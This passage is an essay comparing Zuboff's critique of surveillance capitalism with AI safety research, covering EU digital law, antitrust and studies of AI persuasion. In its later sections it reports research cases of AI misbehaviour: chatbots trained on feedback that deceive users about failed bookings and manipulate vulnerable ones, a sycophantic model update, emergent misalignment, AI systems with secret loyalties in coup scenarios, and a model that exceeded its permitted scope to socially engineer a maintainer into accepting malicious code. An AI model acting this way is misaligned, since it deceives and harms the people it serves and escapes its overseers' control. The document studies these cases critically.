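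The Digital Markets Act limits how the largest companies combine data from different services and requires them to open some products to rivals. The AI Act mostly sets duties based on an AI system's purpose. By Zuboff's reasoning, both laws deal largely with the later effects of data extraction and leave the extraction in place, although the limit on combining data comes closer to addressing it.

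Some of these protections are now getting weaker. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the EU's deregulation drive was weakening the GDPR and delaying the AI Act. Industry thought the drive was too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. On 21 October the member states agreed their position on the data part of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package of changes to its digital laws. According to *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus* (Rudl, 2026), the states want to weaken data protection and open personal data to AI training. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (Berjon), written for the negotiators, finds that a few provisions simplify the law but a larger number would work against the Commission's aims.

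The Commission's proposed changes to workers' data rights may matter most for epistemic inequality. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the proposal weakens these rights for all workers in the EU. Uber drivers have used the GDPR to demand the data the company held on them, and then used that data to defend their rights. Ordinary people have few other ways to find out what a company knows about them.

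At the same time, the Commission wants new rules against manipulation. Bergt (2026), in *EU-Kommission stellt Digitalgesetz vor*, reports its November plan to reform online consumer protection, with rules for video games, traders and influencers. Euronews published *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) the same week. Zuboff could fairly call this a category error, since the EU would be restricting tricks on the screen while making it easier to collect the data behind them. Still, some tricks work without any data about the user, such as making a subscription take one click to start and twenty minutes to cancel.

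### When the state wants the data

A ban needs a government willing to pass it. In Zuboff's "fusion scenario", the government is unwilling because the companies serve the state, and it protects their data collection in return. In her 2022 paper, she discusses this danger alongside the example of China, which had built digital technology into authoritarian rule and was exporting its methods, while Western democracies hesitated between the attractions of surveillance and their own principles.

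In the United States, there is better evidence for one half of this bargain, that companies seek the government's protection, than for the other, that they give it their data. In her introduction to the 2025 essays, Zuboff points to Mark Zuckerberg's warning that January that Meta, Facebook's parent company, would side with Trump against foreign governments that regulate American firms. This is good evidence that Meta was seeking protection from foreign laws, but it doesn't show that the company was handing its data to the government. Europe's retreat can also be explained without fusion. Berjon traces the Omnibus to a widespread belief within Europe that its rules had become too complicated, and to member states' wish for rules friendlier to innovation.

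The warning also creates a problem for Zuboff's own programme. A public institution that held data on health, schooling and movement could do a lot of good, but the data would be just as useful to a government looking for its opponents. A ban that applied only to companies would not prevent that use.

### Is the real problem monopoly, or capitalism?

Cory Doctorow would tackle the size of the companies first. He wants competition authorities to block mergers and break up dominant firms. He also wants interoperability, which would let someone who dislikes Facebook's tracking move to a rival service and still reach friends on Facebook.

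Zuboff thinks this misses the point. In a passage Zygmuntowski quotes from her book, she writes that neither privacy rules nor limits on monopoly have "interrupted the key mechanisms of accumulation". Zygmuntowski answers that governments had hardly tried antitrust, since they had let most mergers through. Zuboff's theory gives another reason to worry about Doctorow's remedy. If competition drives companies to collect more data, five smaller Googles might collect more than one big one.

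Doctorow's best evidence comes from Apple. When Apple let iPhone users stop other companies' apps from tracking them, surveillance fell because those companies received less data, but Apple's own advertising business grew dramatically and its power increased. A ban that restricted only the passing of data between companies could have the same effect on a larger scale, because the biggest companies have the most data of their own. This is a good reason to pursue both remedies together. Doctorow himself favours privacy law, and expects smaller companies to be less able to lobby against it.

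Other critics blame capitalism itself. Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism a "rogue mutation", but Zygmuntowski replies that it is the system "working as designed". In *Capitalism’s new clothes* (2019), the technology critic Evgeny Morozov traces her critique to disappointment. In 1988 she hoped that computers, wisely used, would give workers more scope for abstract and imaginative thought, but companies used them differently. In *The Support Economy* (2002), she and James Maxmin similarly hoped that businesses would finally serve the individual customer. On this reading, she is defending a better capitalism that never quite existed, and companies forbidden to profit from surveillance will find another way to exploit people.

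They may well do so. But mill owners also found other ways to make money after they lost their youngest workers, and the children were still better off. The critics' objection is a good reason to doubt that a ban would rescue democracy by itself, as Zuboff sometimes writes as if it would, but it isn't much of an argument against the ban. Zygmuntowski's alternative is for users to own the platforms, with some three billion people running a "Fairbook Co-op" in place of Facebook. He expects the drive to watch people to disappear once users are in control. That seems optimistic, since a co-operative also has bills to pay, and its members might vote for targeted advertising over a monthly fee.

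### What a workable ban would have to settle

A law against secret data collection would first have to define "secret". If a consent banner is enough to make collection open, companies will add another banner and keep collecting. If it isn't, the law has to prohibit some uses of data even when people agree to them, and Zuboff's principle that people should decide what becomes data is no longer enough to determine what the law should allow.

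A regulator would also have to decide which data a service needs, though companies know far more than the regulator about their own systems. It might be easier to begin with what companies sell, because a company can hide what it collects but has to tell advertisers what they are buying. A law could let a chatbot choose advertisements based on the question it has just received, but not on earlier conversations. This would remove much of the reason to hoard the data, which is what Zuboff means by interrupting demand. It would not stop an insurer from using a patient's breathing-machine records to cut a payment, so such uses would need a separate rule.

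Enforcement across borders is difficult but possible. Brazil's Supreme Court banned X for 40 days when the company failed to comply with legal requirements, an episode that appears in the essays Zuboff introduced. A country with a large market can threaten a ban more easily than a country with a small one.

A ban would also have to deal with the data that companies already have and the AI models they have trained on it. Removing a record's influence from a model is much harder than deleting the record. But a ban that applied only to new data would leave the largest companies with two decades of records that no competitor could lawfully collect.

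## How does her view compare with the concerns of AI safety researchers?

Zuboff worries about AI that does what its owners want, whereas AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent serious harm from AI systems, have worried mostly about misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. The two accounts overlap a good deal on manipulation and concentrated power. But a perfectly controllable system could still do most of what Zuboff fears, and ending data extraction altogether would not stop a company from building a system that nobody can control.

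| | Zuboff | AI safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes the harm | Companies that profit from predicting and shaping behaviour, and governments that let them | AI systems with unintended goals, people who misuse AI, and developers racing one another |
| How it comes about | Companies secretly take data, infer what people will do and steer them | Training produces goals or habits that nobody chose, or powerful people gain a tool that never refuses |
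| What people lose | Privacy, self-determination and democracy | Control over AI and, in the worst case, their lives |
| What would prevent it | A ban on the secret mass extraction of data | Better training, testing and monitoring, and perhaps a halt until these work |

Zuboff blames surveillance capitalism rather than technology itself. The headline image of her interview with Naughton carries the line "Technology is the puppet, but surveillance capitalism is the puppet master." Safety researchers fear that the technology might start to act on its own, but many also blame the market. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, told CBS News that AI companies were stuck in a "race to the bottom", and he wants the US government to step in. Zuboff's 2022 paper opens with a similar complaint about absent government: "Surveillance capitalism is what happened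 when US democracy stood down." However, the companies she criticises compete for data, whereas Tegmark is concerned about competition to build the most capable system.

The losses that Zuboff and AI safety researchers warn about differ in scale. Zuboff told The Irish Times that people need "a right to sanctuary". Someone without that right may still live a long and comfortable life. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

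Zuboff does not appear to have said anything in public about extinction risk, superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at almost everything) or the open letters on these subjects. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), citing an interview from July 2025, says she thinks talk of a superintelligent takeover distracts the public from corporate power. But the article doesn't quote her on superintelligence and argues for the same view itself, so it is not enough evidence to attribute that view to her.

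### Systems that learn to change people

The AI safety argument closest to Zuboff's is in *Human Compatible*, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell published in 2019, the same year as her book. Russell considers a recommendation system that is meant to maximise clicks. It can get more clicks by learning what each user likes and showing more of it, or by changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict. Russell thinks people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the system may learn to push users towards the extremes.

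Suppose a user clicks on 10 of every 100 moderate political stories. The user clicks on only 5 of every 100 angrier stories at first, but after a month of them the user is angrier too and clicks on 20. A system that scores each recommendation separately will keep showing moderate stories, but one that learns from a whole year's clicks will switch to the angrier ones, because the clicks gained over the next eleven months outweigh those lost in the first. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting angrier users or knowing that the software is producing them.

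Russell's argument fills a gap in Zuboff's account. She describes companies that decide to intervene in people's behaviour, whereas he shows how a company could end up doing so merely by choosing what to reward. But he had little direct evidence that this had happened. The Facebook experiment on like-minded sources found no polarising effect, which counts somewhat against his political example, although it did not test a system that had learned to change people.

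Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained small language models to win approval from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and travel bookings. The chatbots learned to say that a booking had gone through when it had failed, and to encourage a recovering addict to take drugs. Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were open to manipulation, a chatbot could learn to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else, so a company that tested it on typical users could easily miss the problem. Extra safety training helped in some cases, but in others the manipulation became subtler. Real people may be harder to fool than simulated users.

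A milder case affected real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it began to praise bad ideas and agree with almost anything. The company withdrew the update within days. It said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its other tests looked good and the few users who had tried it seemed to like it.

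Russell's argument explains the training fairly well, since people enjoy agreement and a model that learns from their approval will learn to agree. Zuboff's helps explain the launch, because a company competing for users had an obvious reason to trust the numbers over the testers. But ChatGPT carried no advertising at the time, and ratings that a company uses to improve its product aren't behavioural surplus by her definition. A ban on extracting surplus would therefore not have applied to them.

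### Open and hidden persuasion

Flattery may keep people talking without changing their minds. Researchers now have much better measurements of persuasion than they did when Zuboff wrote her book. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

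The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had since received coaching. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

In another experiment, an AI was also better than professional fundraisers at persuading people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. But five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, the researchers could detect no effect on a new decision to donate.

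The participants had agreed to take part in these conversations and could see the arguments. Zuboff is more concerned with influence that people don't notice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

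This is strong evidence against the idea that a company could quietly transform its users' politics by slipping arguments into ordinary chats, but weaker evidence that people can resist hidden arguments. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between receiving a message and accepting it. A chatbot that waits for users to mention economic policy may rarely get to make its arguments. If it raised the subject itself, users would be more likely to notice.

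Commercial steering doesn't have that difficulty, because someone who asks a chatbot which mattress to buy has already raised the subject, and the seller needs only a purchase. Zuboff's instrumentarian power is supposed to work without changing anyone's beliefs, so an experiment on political attitudes can't settle whether it works on shoppers. Even in politics, a lasting shift of one point could change the result of a close election.

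The result offers safety researchers only limited comfort. One of their fears is that a misaligned AI might persuade its human supervisors to trust it. Supervisors read the system's arguments as part of their job, so the open conversation is the more relevant comparison.

Zuboff's emphasis on unequal knowledge also has some support. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a card before the chat that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive intent and its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion by at least 2 points on each of the 60 issues, whereas a simple label did little. However, Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the striking persuasion results of these studies have not carried over to the real world.

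### Who still needs the public?

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying persuasive AI could gain power even if everyone had equal access to it, because those companies decide which positions their models argue for. Two AI safety works take the concern about concentrated power much further.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that people who seize power need help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse an illegal order, but AI systems that replace them might not refuse. They identify three dangers: an AI workforce loyal to whoever heads an institution, AI systems with secret loyalties built into them, and a small group with exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Such a coup resembles Zuboff's fusion scenario, but the plotters wouldn't need an advertising business or a profile of every citizen, and their plan would work best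 if the AI were perfectly aligned with them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without anyone plotting it or any single AI system rebelling. Governments and companies listen to ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, they will need people less, and votes and consumer choices will lose some of their influence. Each step may look sensible, since a company that replaces its staff with cheaper software is only keeping up with its rivals.

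The companies Zuboff describes, by contrast, need people. In a passage from her book quoted by The Intercept (2019), she revives Karl Marx's image of capitalism as a vampire, but one that feeds on human experience instead of labour. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that might eventually have no use for people, which would leave people with less bargaining power. If they are right, Zuboff's focus on extraction could overlook a stage at which companies stop caring what most people do.

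The two camps already work together in politics. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign on extreme risks, alongside Public Citizen and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaign against corporate power. The Future of Life Institute summarises its warning as one about replacing humans and "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions", and the second part closely resembles Zuboff's own concern.

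### Obedient and disobedient machines

The two views differ most clearly over an AI that works as its developer intended. An advertising firm might build one to sell expensive loans. The system would use people's private messages to work out who is short of money, wait until each of them is likely to give in, and then make an offer. It would never deceive the firm and would stop whenever the firm told it to. Zuboff would see this as a pure case of surveillance capitalism, but a researcher who asks only whether a system pursues its developer's goals would consider it aligned.

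Few safety researchers would be happy with that answer, and many would call the case misuse. Developers can also build systems that refuse some orders. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told several models to argue for conspiracy theories and found that the models could substantially increase people's belief in them. One model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused. Such limits protect people from a developer's customers, but not from a developer that has itself chosen to go into the loans business.

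Misalignment can also arise where nobody is watching users or selling anything. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws that the answers did not mention. The model then gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the examples included a harmless reason for wanting flawed code, such as a security class. Zuboff's theory can help explain why a company might rush such a model to market, but not why training on flawed code made the model hostile to people.

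Manipulation doesn't require a commercial motive. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes an incident in the institute's own testing that summer. A model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its permitted scope and used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. No customer had paid for the maintainer to be influenced.

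### Different laws for different harms

Existing AI safety laws would do little about the loan seller. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. It defines a catastrophic risk roughly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, for example through a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law restricts the extraction of personal data, and a developer could comply with both even if its AI ruined thousands of borrowers one at a time.

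Zuboff's ban would stop the loan seller from reading those messages, but it would not make a misaligned system safe. The flawed code that produced misalignment in Betley's experiment contained no browsing histories. The ban also would not remove the main incentive to build more capable systems, at least at a company like OpenAI, which gets most of its revenue from customers who pay for its products.

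The safety proposal most like abolition is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Zuboff's ban has no conditions for lifting it, because she objects to the extraction itself, not to how safely companies do it. Zuboff and safety researchers might agree more easily on outside inspection. An auditor with access to a company's systems could look for secret loyalties and unexpected behaviour, and also check what the company does with people's conversations.

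Critics close to Zuboff's position raise the serious objection to AI safety that making AI controllable makes it more useful to whoever controls it. They also suspect the AI companies' motives. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, in an interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, calls the companies' approach "a ploy for regulatory capture" that lets them avoid liability under existing laws. The suspicion is reasonable, but a warning can be convenient for a company and still be true. The suspicion also applies poorly to the work on coups and disempowerment, which treats the companies' own power as part of the danger.

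Safety research exposes a different weakness in Zuboff's account. If technology is only a puppet, changing its owner should be enough to change what it does. But even a public laboratory that trained a model to design medicines, with every patient's consent and no advertisers, would still have to find out what else the model had learned.
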